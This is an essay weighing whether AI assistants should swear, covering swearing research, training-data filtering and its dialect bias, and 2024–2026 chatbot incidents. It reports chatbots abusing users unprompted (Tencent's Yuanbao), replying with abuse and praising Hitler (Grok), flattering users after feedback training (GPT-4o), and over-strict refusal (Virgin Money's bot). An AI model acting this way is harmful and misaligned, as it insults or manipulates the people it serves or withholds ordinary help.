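# Should an AI assistant ever swear? The positions and the evidence from research on swearing

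## What swearing is and the ways an assistant can do it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rarely swear on their own, but they usually will if a user asks or if the developer (the company or person who builds a product on the model) has allowed it. In 2026 users started noticing that some assistants swore uninvited, and people disagreed about whether they should. Most of the relevant research is about people swearing in front of other people. Linguists have counted swear words in recordings, and psychologists have measured how the words affect the body.

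Models' restraint about swearing comes from training. *When Detection Fails* (2025) studied whether software can identify machine-written tweets. In its data, almost every tweet containing a swear word was written by a human, though the humans rarely swore either (a rate of around 3.5%). After further training on real tweets mild enough to pass OpenAI's moderation filters, the models went back to swearing at close to the human rate. So a model that doesn't swear still has the vocabulary, and a developer could probably make it swear again without meaning to.

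### What counts as swearing

Robbie Love's *Swearing in informal spoken English* (2021) discusses three criteria from the linguists Lars-Gunnar Andersson and Peter Trudgill, which are the usual starting point for defining swearing. The word refers to something taboo or stigmatised, the speaker doesn't mean it literally, and it can express strong emotion or attitude. In "the fucking printer has jammed again", "fucking" refers to sex, but the speaker is using it to express annoyance rather than in its literal sense.

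Linguists disagree about whether swearing has to be non-literal. Love reports that scholars who exclude literal uses are in the minority, and sides against them, citing the case of someone who says "I fucked him" at a family meal. Most people at the table would say they had heard swearing. Grammar gives the minority some support, though. A Stanford University linguistics handout contrasts "The bloody dog is on the couch", which can be a complaint about a dog with no blood on it, with "The dog is bloody", which can only be about blood. The same handout records the view of the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, that the f-word has a sexual connotation in every context. That seems plainly wrong when someone is swearing about a printer. The narrower, non-literal definition is more useful for assistants, because whether a chatbot may describe sex in crude words is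 a question about sexual content.

Deciding whether an assistant swore doesn't require settling what a language model feels, because swearing usually, but not always, expresses or stresses feeling. *The pragmatics of swearing* (Jay and Janschewitz, 2008) defines swearing as taboo language used to express the speaker's emotional state and communicate it to listeners. On a strict reading, an assistant could swear only if it had an emotional state to express, but that reading would also exclude plenty of human swearing. *The Utility and Ubiquity of Taboo Words* (Jay, 2009) points out that much of it is conversational habit ("This CD is fucking great"), with no motive beyond fitting in with how everyone else is talking. Laboratory researchers also count repeating a swear word on instruction as swearing, as the definition in *The effect of swearing on error-related negativity* (2025) does.

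Some cases are harder:

- **"Damn"** passes, but only just, because religious taboos have weakened. Researchers don't agree on whether to count words this mild. Jay's ten commonest public swear words include "damn", "hell" and "oh my god", while Love's list of 16 leaves out all three.
- **"Bloody"** depends on where you are. Tourism Australia once ran a global advert with the line "So where the bloody hell are you". According to the University of Queensland's *Global study finds Australians are third most prolific swearers* (2025), Canada banned it, Britain kept it off television and billboards, and Singapore censored it.
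- **"WTF" and "f\*\*k"** leave out some or all of the taboo word, but the reader fills it in. There is evidence that the exact form matters, though: Love describes an experiment in which people found it more stressful to say a swear word aloud than to say "f-word" or "c-word". I​t seems fair to call the disguised versions swearing at reduced strength.
- **A slur** demeans a group of people. Jay lists slurs among taboo words, but "the fucking printer" demeans nobody, and an argument for letting an assistant say "shit" does nothing to justify a slur. Different norms apply, so the two need separate treatment.
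- **An insult with no taboo words** isn't swearing. Jay's example is "What's wrong with you?", which can be abusive without a single rude word in it. An assistant could obey a ban on profanity perfectly and still be cruel.

### What people use it for, and how often

People swear for release, as when someone alone in a garage drops a hammer on their foot and shouts "fuck!" They also swear for emphasis ("it's fucking freezing out there") and for humour, as in the Australian "no wucking furries", a scrambled "no fucking worries". They swear to show solidarity, as when a nurse coming off a double shift says "what a shit night" to a colleague who worked it too. They also swear to attack, as in "fuck off".

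Swearing to show solidarity is unusual because it gets its value from the taboo. In *The power of swearing*, a review of research across several disciplines, Stapleton, Beers Fägersten and colleagues (2022) explain that people can't swear just anywhere, so swearing in front of someone implies "I trust you enough to swear in your presence". Jay gives more weight to anger and frustration, which accompanied about two-thirds of the swearing in his data.

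The difference between swearing *at* someone and swearing *alongside* them matters a good deal for assistants. "Fuck off" is an attack on the listener. Someone who says "this fucking bug" to a programmer who has been fighting it all afternoon is taking the programmer's side. But listeners don't always distinguish the two. Stapleton and colleagues give the example of "Where are they fucking going?", the sort of thing a driver might say. It is aimed at nobody present but can still come across as hostile to others who are there.

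Jay combines several counts of recorded speech and estimates that 0.5% to 0.7% of the words people say are taboo words, or roughly 80 to 90 a day for an average speaker. In one study that recorded people over two days, the rate ranged from zero to 3.4%. For comparison, "we", "us" and "our" together made up 1% of words in the same study. Ten words and phrases account for about 80% of public swearing, and "fuck" and "shit" alone account for a third to a half.

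Love's figures for British conversation are lower, at 0.23% of words in the early 1990s and 0.14% in the mid-2010s. Love's shorter word list may explain part of the gap with Jay. Love hesitates to call the drop a real decline, because the later speakers knew they were being recorded and most of the earlier ones didn't. The fall in "bloody" stands out, from 647 to 128 uses per million words, while "fuck" hardly changed.

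Written English on the public web is much cleaner. For Monash Lens' *201 ways to say ‘f\*ck’* (2025), the linguists Martin Schweinberger and Kate Burridge searched 1.7 billion words from 20 English-speaking regions. The text came from news, blogs, and the websites of organisations and governments, and excluded social media and private messages. Vulgar words, counted in 597 forms including "wtf" and creative spellings such as "4rseholes", made up 0.036% of the American text, 0.025% of the British and 0.022% of the Australian. On Twitter the figure is about 1% of words, according to *Taboo language across the globe* (Sulpizio and colleagues, 2024).

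"Swear as much as a normal person does" gives an assistant almost no guidance. At Jay's lower rate it would swear once every 200 words, and at the American web rate about once every 2,800. Which rate is normal depends on whether a chat with an assistant is more like talking to a friend or reading a website, and it can be either, sometimes within the same conversation.

### Where the words get their power

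Swear words affect people in ways that other words don't. Stapleton and colleagues gather evidence that people remember them better, are distracted by them during other tasks, and sweat slightly more when they see or hear them, which researchers measure as skin conductance. There are also experiments on pain and physical strength. Nobody has established why swear words have these effects.

Neither the sound of a swear word nor its literal meaning can explain its force. The tennis player Emma Raducanu told an Italian television interviewer that a friend had taught her to say "che cazzo?" (roughly "what the fuck?"), then saw the faces around her and had to ask whether she had just sworn on camera. In *Swearing as a Response to Pain*, Stephens and Robertson (2020) tested two invented swear words, "fouch" and "twizpipe". Volunteers rated both as funnier and more emotional than a neutral word,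 but saying them didn't relieve pain. Euphemisms that mean the same thing as swear words don't produce the same jump in skin conductance.

That leaves learning, and the popular theory is that people learn to react to swear words by being punished for saying them. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a bell in a similar way, because they kept hearing it when they were fed. A child says a bad word, a parent shouts, and the child feels frightened or ashamed. After enough repetitions, the word alone triggers some of that feeling, and it still does decades later. In Keele University's *Researchers study how swearing gets its power to elicit emotional responses*, the psychologist Richard Stephens calls this the "soap and water" hypothesis and says the evidence for it is weak.

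The evidence that childhood punishment gives swear words their force is weak. Jay and two colleagues collected 47 written accounts and 211 survey responses from American college students, most of whom remembered getting in trouble for swearing as children. This shows that punishment is common, but not that it gave the words their force. Stapleton and colleagues could find only one study that tested the link directly. Among its 26 participants, skin conductance rose more in those who said their parents or others had punished them for swearing, but the study measured punishment with only one survey question.

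Better evidence comes from people who speak several languages, who generally react more strongly to swearing in their first language. This suggests that early experience matters, but it doesn't show that the experience was punishment. Stapleton and colleagues note that other children often reward swearing with attention and admiration, and that some parents don't mind it at all. It is reasonable to believe that people learn the reaction but remain unsure how.

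A reader learned to react to swear words long before any chatbot used them, and may have been punished for saying them as a child. We would therefore expect an assistant's "shit" to have at least some of the usual effect on the reader, even though the model itself was never punished for swearing. We can't determine from the theory of conditioning how much of that effect remains when the reader knows that a machine wrote the word.

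### The ways an assistant can swear

The question "Should an assistant swear?" covers several different uses of swear words. The least controversial is mentioning a swear word in order to quote, translate or explain it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts designed to elicit profanity to test how much of it disappeared when parts of a model were disabled. Most of those prompts were requests to mention swear words. A learner of English wants to know which words to avoid, a parent wants to know which ones to keep a son from using, and somebody running a website needs an unabbreviated list for a filter, for which an answer like "the f-word" is useless.

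In fiction and lyrics, the assistant composes the line instead of just repeating it, but the voice belongs to a character. Overly clean language is a fault in this kind of writing. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) compared real cyberbullying conversations with ones written by language models, and found that GPT used far less profanity, probably because of its safety training. Grok used more than the real conversations did, with a profanity rate of 37.64% in the bully's messages. Models' swearing can also be dull. In *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025), they kept repeating the same insult, while human writers used a variety.

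An assistant can also swear because the user asked for that style, for example by typing "talk to me like a drunk sailor." The assistant is then speaking as itself, or nearly, but with the user's permission.

The swearing that users noticed in 2026 was unprompted and in the assistant's own voice. For example, someone might write that they have just deleted the only copy of their thesis, and the assistant might open its reply with "Oh shit" before explaining how to recover the file. The assistant (or its training) chose those words, and the user might find them warm, or unprofessional and a little creepy.

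Swearing at the user is worse, and it is hard to justify outside a game the user has set up, such as a roast. The problem is mostly the insult rather than the profanity, since "you're an idiot" is nearly as bad as "you're a fucking idiot".

Finally, a model can swear in its reasoning text, which it writes before or between its messages and which users mostly don't see. This is the closest an assistant gets to swearing alone. But not every rude word in reasoning text is an outburst. The paper on toxic texts takes the first half of its title, "So let's replace this phrase with insult", from this sort of text, and there the model is doing the task it was given.

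Most of the disagreement is about the assistant's own voice. Someone can think that a chatbot should translate a filthy joke accurately and also think that it should never tell a user "that's a shit situation". There are three main positions:

1. An assistant should never swear in its own voice, even when the user asks.
2. An assistant should swear when it judges that swearing fits the person and the moment, whether or not anyone has asked.
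3. An assistant should stay clean by default, and users and developers should be able to change that.

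## The case for never swearing

Under an outright ban, which can sound prudish, the assistant never swears in its own voice, even if the user insists. The best argument for a ban is commercial. A company's assistant talks with an enormous number of strangers. Most of them gain very little from an "oh shit", and a few may mind it a great deal.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for never swearing starts with the risk of offending users. A user who enjoys a swear word has a slightly nicer chat, while one who hates it might complain, cancel, or persuade a school to drop the product. Hardly anyone cancels because a chatbot wrote "that's awful" when "that's shit" would have been funnier. So never swearing can be the better policy even if most users would have liked it.

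It isn't clear that many people would mind an assistant swearing. Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025), in *Oh F\*\*k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, studied robots that reacted to their own mistakes with a curse, a clean remark, or silence. They ran two online studies using videos (76 students, then 98 members of the US public) and tried the robot in person on a campus with 52 people. Acknowledging the mistake aloud usually helped, but cursing while doing so made little difference. These average results could still hide the few people who are furious when an assistant swears, and the argument is about them. A bigger problem for the argument is that the difference between the harm of swearing and the harm of not swearing matters most when the assistant doesn't know who it is talking to. Someone who types "feel free to swear" has removed most of the risk, so the argument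 supports caution with strangers but is a poor reason to refuse a request to swear.

Caution is more attractive for an AI assistant because its mistakes can be repeated across many conversations. A person who swears at the wrong moment offends the people in the room. If training has made a model slightly too free with "fuck", it will make the same misjudgement whenever the situation arises, which will be often if it has a billion users. Some of those users are children, and the assistant often can't tell which.

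Children are a reason to keep a children's product clean, and perhaps any product where the user's age is unknown, but they aren't much of a reason to refuse to swear with a 45-year-old using a service for adults. Children also know the words already. *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022), which looked at automatic transcripts of children's videos on YouTube, draws on a list of 76 taboo words that researchers had recorded children aged one to ten using. That won't reassure a parent who knows that a seven-year-old says "shit" and still doesn't want the homework helper to say it.

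Another premise is that a machine may have no feeling for a swear word to express. When a friend says "fuck, that's rough", part of the comfort comes from believing that the friend was moved. If nothing moved the assistant, its swearing is fake intimacy. But the same argument would rule out "I'm sorry to hear that" and "congratulations!", which few people want to ban. And as Jay pointed out, plenty of human swearing is habit.

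Hostile words from a machine can also read as real anger, whether or not any feeling lies behind them. In January 2026 a user asked Yuanbao, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Tencent, for help with some code. According to EyeShenzhen (2026), the chatbot called him annoying and a waste of other people's time, then told him to get lost, though he had typed nothing rude. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reports that people online wondered whether an angry human had written the replies, and that Tencent checked its logs and found no sign that one had. Such reactions give defenders of a ban a better argument than the one about sincerity, though only against swearing *at* people.

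### Screenshots, and the DPD chatbot

Users can also share an assistant's replies outside the conversation. The standard cautionary example is from January 2024, when Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, was trying to find a missing parcel through the support chatbot of the delivery firm DPD. It couldn't help him or connect him to a human, so he started playing with it and got a joke, then a poem about a useless chatbot named DPD. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that he asked it to recommend better delivery firms and to be "over the top in your hatred", and it called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world.

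When a customer asked DPD's chatbot to swear, it replied that it wasn't allowed to, and then did so anyway: "Fuck yeah! I'll do my best to be as helpful as possible" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). One of the posts about it got 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD blamed an error after a system update and disabled the AI part of the chat. *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an entry in the OECD's incident database, lists the damage to the firm's reputation as a harm.

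Beauchamp had asked the bot to swear and its reply was cheerful, yet he wrote that it "swore at me", and the BBC's headline also used "at". Once the screenshot was shared outside the chat, the distinction between swearing at a customer and swearing because the customer asked was lost. This is the best evidence for refusing to swear even on request, but it is only one incident, and the poem probably embarrassed DPD as much as the swearing did. The bot's first answer also suggests that DPD had already banned swearing and that the ban failed.

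A chatbot that is too strict about language can also put a company in the news. In January 2025 the commentator David Birch asked a Virgin Money chatbot about merging two savings accounts. It told him not to use words like that, apparently meaning "virgin". *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'* (Hogg, 2025) reports that the bank apologised and removed the chatbot, an older model, but insisted that there was more to the error than one banned word.

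The last premise is that companies answer for what their assistants say, and most customers don't accept blaming the model as an excuse. Tencent apologised to the programmer, and in February it had to apologise again. TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) describes a man in Xi'an who asked for a festive New Year's image and, after several rounds of changes, got one with an obscene insult about his mother.

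Courts may be more forgiving than customers. Ivy Liang, a lawyer, describes a case in which a chatbot gave a wrong university address and "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026 because Chinese courts consider whether the company was at fault. That case involved a false statement in one country, so it doesn't settle much about profanity elsewhere. Yuanbao's "get lost" is more awkward for the ban, because no profanity filter would have caught it and Tencent needed a rule against abusing users instead.

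### How developers keep a model clean

A language model learns to write by predicting text, mostly from the web, so one way to stop it swearing is to remove the swearing from its training text. A blocklist is a crude tool for this. Engineers at the picture agency Shutterstock wrote the best-known one, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", to clean up search suggestions. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) reports that their guiding question was what they wouldn't want to *suggest* that people look at, which is a sensible test for a search box.

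Google engineers then used the list to build C4, a collection of web pages for training language models. They deleted every page that contained any word on the list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that this step removed about 30 million pages and a fifth of the text.

Other developers wrote their own lists of blocked words. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a list of 36,289 words, which the developers say they kept cautious because word blocking can discard a lot of text. *Fietje* (2024), which presents a Dutch model, describes a less cautious list and acknowledges that it includes "zak", which can be an insult but is also the ordinary word for a bag.

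A toxicity classifier is subtler. People label thousands of messages as toxic or not, and a program learns to predict the labels for new text. The program scores each document, and the developer drops those above some threshold. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) cites recommended thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, so two developers with the same classifier can end up with very different data.

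Preference training comes later, when the model can already write. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers usually use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people would pick. They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher. If annotators usually choose "that sounds frustrating" over "that sounds fucking frustrating", the assistant becomes more likely to write the clean version, even though nobody wrote a rule against swearing. This probably affects how an assistant talks more directly than filtering does, because it works on replies instead of web pages.

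Developers can also filter the output. It is cheap, and it has all the faults of a blocklist.

### What the filters threw away

The filter removes a whole page if it contains one listed word, however the word is used. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives a harmless example from a collection of news text, in which someone feels the urge to stand up and shout "fuck" after a couple of weeks with the in-laws. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages that C4's blocklist had removed, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law and politics.

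The blocklist also affected some groups more than others, because they use the listed words more or are written about with them. It removed 42% of the pages that Dodge and colleagues classed as African American English and 32% of those they classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for white-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Dodge and colleagues warned that models trained on the remaining text would work badly for the people it excluded, and they advised against using blocklists at all.

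The 42% figure relies on an automatic tool, trained on tweets, to identify which pages were African American English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later asked native speakers to check pages that the same tool had picked out of C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and many of the rest were things like lists of search terms and rappers' names. The blocklist clearly removed a larger share of some kinds of text than others, but how much real African American writing it removed is less certain.

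Classifiers had a similar problem, which Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. It went roughly like this:

1. Paid annotators labelled tweets as offensive or not, seeing only the text. They were much more likely to choose "offensive" for tweets in African American English, where "ass" can be a harmless part of the grammar.
2. A classifier trained on those labels learned to treat the dialect as a sign of offence. It wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, against 9% of those in white-aligned English.
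3. Tools already in public use behaved the same way. Perspective, a toxicity scorer from a Google sister company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%.

Sap and colleagues also told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in. The share of African American English tweets that the annotators said could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. Part of the drop may come from annotators not wanting to look prejudiced, but it suggests that the labelling was partly at fault.

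### What newer work finds

These are old results about old systems, and some developers have since changed their methods. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports filtering adult sites by web address to avoid losing legal, medical and minority text. But the bias remains. Deas and colleagues tested 16 more recent filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American text than mainstream white text. C4's blocklist did partly work, as they also found that it had removed a good deal of text that native speakers thought a model shouldn't produce.

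Evidence that reward models disfavour African American English is mixed. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on prompts and replies that software had converted into African American English. All 17 were less accurate at predicting which reply people preferred, by four percentage points on average, and scored the mainstream wording higher. One model favoured refusing to reveal a partner's phone PIN, but favoured revealing it when the same question was in dialect. On pairs of texts written by people, however, 11 of the 17 gave the African American English version the higher average score, so some of the effect may come from the software's stilted conversions.

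*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites 2021 tests in which four moderation systems handled harmless profanity, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly but misread most friendly uses of reclaimed slurs. In the paper's own tests, a word list, a toxicity classifier and three newer safety models flagged 26% to 61% of harmless English sentences that resembled hate speech, including ones that quoted hate to oppose it. Error rates on everyday text should be lower, because the sentences were deliberately difficult and the safety models were built to screen requests to chatbots. The company behind the paper sells an alternative to these tools.

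Live platforms make the same mistakes. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested the moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch on more than 107,000 comments. The tool blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to teach or encourage, and on some datasets it missed up to 94% of hateful comments. It caught all of the missed comments after the researchers added slurs to them.

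None of this refutes a ban on swearing, because most of these filters act on what a model reads or what users write, while the ban covers what the assistant writes back. A developer could let the model read everything, so that it understands a user who says "I saw his ass yesterday", and still train it to answer without swearing. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so whether a model should understand a way of speaking is a separate question from whether it should imitate it. The evidence does rule out the easiest way of enforcing the ban, which is to match words.

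### Quotation, translation and fiction

A ban on the words themselves would cover much more than outbursts. The assistant couldn't quote the DPD chatbot's reply, translate a threatening message for someone who needs to judge the threat, or write believable dialogue for a soldier. *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that used an early OpenAI model, applied a ban like this to fiction. According to *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023), a function replaced any of 114 listed words with asterisks. The list left out "goddamned", and the ban was only a default because players could turn the function off.

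Public opinion on this is hard to judge. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) surveyed people on whether chatbots should refuse "requests that lead the model to generate offensive language". That could mean requests to write abuse or to translate it, and people might well answer differently for each.

Whether a defender of the ban can accept these exceptions depends on the reason for the ban. If the reason is that a machine has no feeling to express, translation is fine, since a translator doesn't have to be angry to translate an angry sentence. If the worry is screenshots, the exception is a real risk, because a cropped translation looks just like an outburst. The sensible version of the ban accepts that risk and covers only the assistant's own voice. But a user can then get most of what the ban was supposed to prevent by asking for a story about a foul-mouthed character who fixes Python code. OpenAI's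 and Anthropic's rules let users ask for crude language directly, so their users don't need this workaround.

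## The case for swearing when the assistant judges that it fits

On this view an assistant should decide when a swear word fits, as people do. If someone has spent ten minutes complaining that their landlord kept the deposit, a friend can tell without asking that "what a bastard" would be welcome. Linguists use the term "accommodation" for this shift towards another person's way of speaking, and most people do it without noticing.

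Waiting for permission to swear also has drawbacks. Asking "Would you mind if I swore?" is probably worse than either swearing or not swearing, because it shifts the conversation from the user's problem to the assistant's manners. And some users who would enjoy a more casual assistant will never think to ask for one.

A careful tone can also lose customers, which weakens the commercial argument for a ban. In early 2026, ChatGPT often soothed people who weren't upset. Entrepreneur reports that users felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information, and that some cancelled their subscriptions over it. OpenAI promised that a new model would reduce "the cringe". But these users wanted less emotion from the assistant, so a plain answer would have suited them as well as one with swearing.

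Another argument is about character. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies more on rules of action. If a developer wants an assistant with good character, a list of forbidden words seems an odd thing to give it, because people of good character don't need a rule to stop them swearing at a stranger's funeral. So perhaps the assistant should be able to use any word and learn when each one fits.

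That is a decent argument for trusting the assistant's judgement, but it doesn't show that good judgement would favour swearing. Plenty of warm, funny people never swear. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's October 2026 rewrite of its rules cut passages on loving humanity and being curious as "style guidance", when he thinks they mattered more than style. It would be hard to make the same complaint about cutting swear words.

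The arguments from adaptation and from character also support different kinds of assistant. An assistant with a character of its own might say "shit" to somebody who never swears, because that's how it talks. This is much harder to defend than an assistant that adapts and swears only with people who swear.

### ChatGPT in August 2026

In August 2026 users began posting screenshots of ChatGPT swearing in ordinary conversations. Graham Barlow, an editor at the technology site TechRadar, was chatting with it about the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen* when it described a character's actions as fucking awful. In *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, he writes that the swearing surprised him, but that he liked it and thought it improved the conversation. His colleagues had noticed the swearing too, and a search turned up two Reddit threads about it.

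Barlow writes that ChatGPT swore before he did, though he had already said things like "God damn". Jay's list of common swear words includes "damn", so by that list Barlow swore first, and ChatGPT then used stronger language.

Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift* relays other examples that Business Insider collected, some of them about food. In one recipe, ChatGPT put an expletive in the quantity of thinly sliced green onions. Alexis Boger, who uses ChatGPT for work and recipe ideas, got a suggestion for "big ass kolaches" (a kolache is a filled pastry) and joked about having broken ChatGPT, because it had started copying Boger's own swearing. ChatGPT also swore in a conversation about an outage at GitHub, where programmers store their code.

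Many users seemed delighted by the assistant's swearing, according to *OpenAI’s no good, very bad week* (Choo, Kim and Carr, 2026), though they thought it could sound like a middle schooler who had just learned a naughty word. An Australian told Business Insider that conversations now felt much more natural. Boger found the swearing a bit excessive at first, but then it seemed to taper off.

Some of these examples support the case for swearing better than others. A villain's behaviour and a GitHub outage are both reasonable things to swear about. Green onions in a recipe are not, unless the cook always talks that way. The screenshots also can't show how often assistants swore like this, because people rarely post replies that contain no swearing.

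### Why ChatGPT started swearing

Barlow attributed the swearing to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which the company had updated that week. Under the Spec, models should avoid swearing by default, but this is a guideline that the context of a conversation can override. Barlow had been talking casually and with some passion about characters he disliked, and he concluded that ChatGPT had matched his tone.

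The update is a poor explanation for the change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already contained the passage he relies on in February 2025, including its example of a user who asks for a realistic pirate. If that passage were enough to make ChatGPT swear, the swearing should have started 18 months earlier. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the August update covered teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises in users' questions and a few other matters. They also mention small unspecified edits, but nothing about profanity.

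The swearing also appears to have started before the update. OpenAI announced the update on 18 August, and Choo and colleagues wrote the next day that users had been noticing the swearing for the last few weeks. Publishing a new document also doesn't retrain a running model. Under the Spec's own rules, a model should follow the version that OpenAI trained it on and ignore later ones. So the Spec can explain why OpenAI's rules left room for swearing, but not why ChatGPT began swearing more in August.

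A new model is a more plausible explanation for the surge in swearing. OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 6 August, that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for free users that week. It also changed the model for paying users. Jordan News reports that the surge roughly coincided with the switch to Luna. OpenAI had promised more focused answers and a more consistent tone but had not mentioned profanity, and it declined to comment on the swearing. Barlow also cites OpenAI's aim of making ChatGPT "more conversational", but that phrase comes from a January update to GPT-5.2.

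Whether ChatGPT was copying its users is harder to settle. Boger and several people on Reddit thought it was, but Вильтовский, in *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* ("ChatGPT has started swearing"), quotes a Reddit user who rejected that explanation because they had never used swear words with it. Both accounts could be accurate if the new models needed less encouragement to swear. A casual tone would then be enough, and occasionally a model might swear without any encouragement.

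Choo and colleagues put the question to Luna. Its answer was that some users prefer a "more casual, unfiltered tone" and that models can match this when it fits the conversation. The answer contained no swearing, which suits a question from a journalist. It is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can generate a plausible account of its behaviour without any information about what happened in its training.

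OpenAI had already dealt with one unintended verbal habit earlier in 2026, when ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI traced this to a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose, and had to write a specific instruction to stop it. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the company explained that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, but that the mentions became more frequent from one model to the next.

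The swearing may have been a habit of the same sort. If so, the August episode is a weak test of this position, which is that an assistant should use good judgment to decide when to swear. An assistant that swears out of habit will sometimes do so at the right moment by luck, as may have happened with Barlow.

### Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went much further on purpose. It launched its chatbot Grok in 2023 with a "fun mode" and advertised its rebellious streak. In early 2025 it added a voice personality called "Unhinged", which swore and shouted at people who selected it. But someone who selects a personality called "Unhinged" has asked for what they get. These modes are really an example of letting users choose, and they don't say much about whether an assistant can judge for itself.

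Grok's public replies on X, Musk's social network, are a better test. In March 2025 a user in India asked it to list his ten best "mutuals" (accounts that follow each other). When it didn't answer, he asked again and added a Hindi insult, and Grok replied with Hindi abuse. Other users began provoking it to see what it would say, and India's IT ministry contacted X about the replies.

Grok had adapted to the user, as defenders of this position recommend. But the user was swearing *at* Grok, so when Grok copied him, it swore at him too. An assistant that adapts only by imitation will copy a user's hostility along with their casual tone. A good conversationalist can match the tone without the hostility, as people who work in pubs and hospitals do every day.

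In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's content after it produced vulgar replies about President Erdoğan and others. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, so the legal trouble came from the insults, and insults without swearing might have led to the same order. Grok also praised Hitler that week, shortly after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. With so many problems at once, it is difficult to blame the swearing for any of them.

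### Feeling and false intimacy

In most of the August examples, the assistant doesn't claim to feel anything, so the worry about faked feeling doesn't apply. "Big ass kolaches" describes some pastries, and calling a cartoon villain's actions fucking awful is an emphatic opinion. But in "Fuck, I'm gutted for you", the assistant does claim a feeling. In *Sweary AI*, Wilton (2026) finds it unclear whether swearing in models' reasoning text is a sign of some kind of consciousness or only a statistically likely choice of words in the context. While that remains unclear, an assistant could use phrases like "big ass kolaches" and avoid ones like "I'm gutted".

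False intimacy is a more serious worry. A person who swears around others shows trust by risking disapproval, but an assistant takes no such risk. It can offer the same sign of trust to millions of strangers, and the company behind it benefits if they come back. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) makes the similar point that personalisation could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT.

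An assistant could learn to swear to please users without anyone at the company planning it. In 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that it uses signals such as users' thumbs up and thumbs down in training. The same could happen with swearing if delighted users give a thumbs up to "that's fucking awful", whether or not it helps them.

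Defenders of swearing can reply that clean language hooks users just as well. In March 2026 OpenAI cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which contain no profanity and do little except keep someone reading. Defenders are right that a ban on swearing wouldn't stop an assistant from being manipulative, but swearing can still be manipulative too. Since October 2025 OpenAI's rules have discouraged language that could contribute to emotional reliance on the assistant, and telling a lonely person at 2 a.m. "shit, mate, I'm always here for you" would be a good example. Saying "shit" about a GitHub outage probably doesn't contribute to emotional reliance.

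### Drift and surprise

Casual swearing might also turn into abuse. A language model's next words depend on everything in the conversation, including its own earlier messages, so one "fuck" can make another more likely. A user who swears too strengthens this effect. After an hour, the assistant could go from "this fucking bug" to "your fucking code", and then to insulting the programmer.

There is little evidence that this happens. Grok did become abusive, but xAI had set out to make it edgy. In the examples from TechRadar and Jordan News, ChatGPT swears only about things or fictional people and never insults the user. Models can presumably learn to swear about a printer without swearing at its owner, as most people do. A slower drift is possible when an assistant remembers past conversations, because a user's one furious evening could lead it to swear heavily for months. OpenAI seems to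 have considered the general problem, since Mowshowitz notes that under its October rules, models should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it.

Defenders have most trouble answering the objection that the swearing takes users by surprise. Barlow was a willing audience and still wrote that it "broke my mental model of how ChatGPT talks". Someone sharing a screen with a client, or reading a recipe aloud to a six-year-old, would have liked it less. When an assistant swears on its own judgement, users who never asked for swearing and dislike it have to tell the assistant to stop. They can do so only after they have seen some, and they may not know that asking would work.

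An assistant could avoid most unpleasant surprises by never using a stronger word than the user has. Barlow would have got a "damn", and the Reddit user who never swears would have got no swearing at all. The rule would be sensible, but it would give up much of the position, because the assistant would wait for the user to swear first instead of deciding for itself.

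## The case for a clean default that users and developers can lift

The third position is that an assistant should not swear until the user or the developer has given it a reason to. People who want swearing can still turn it on, whereas an assistant that swears by default can't take back a word that someone didn't want to read.

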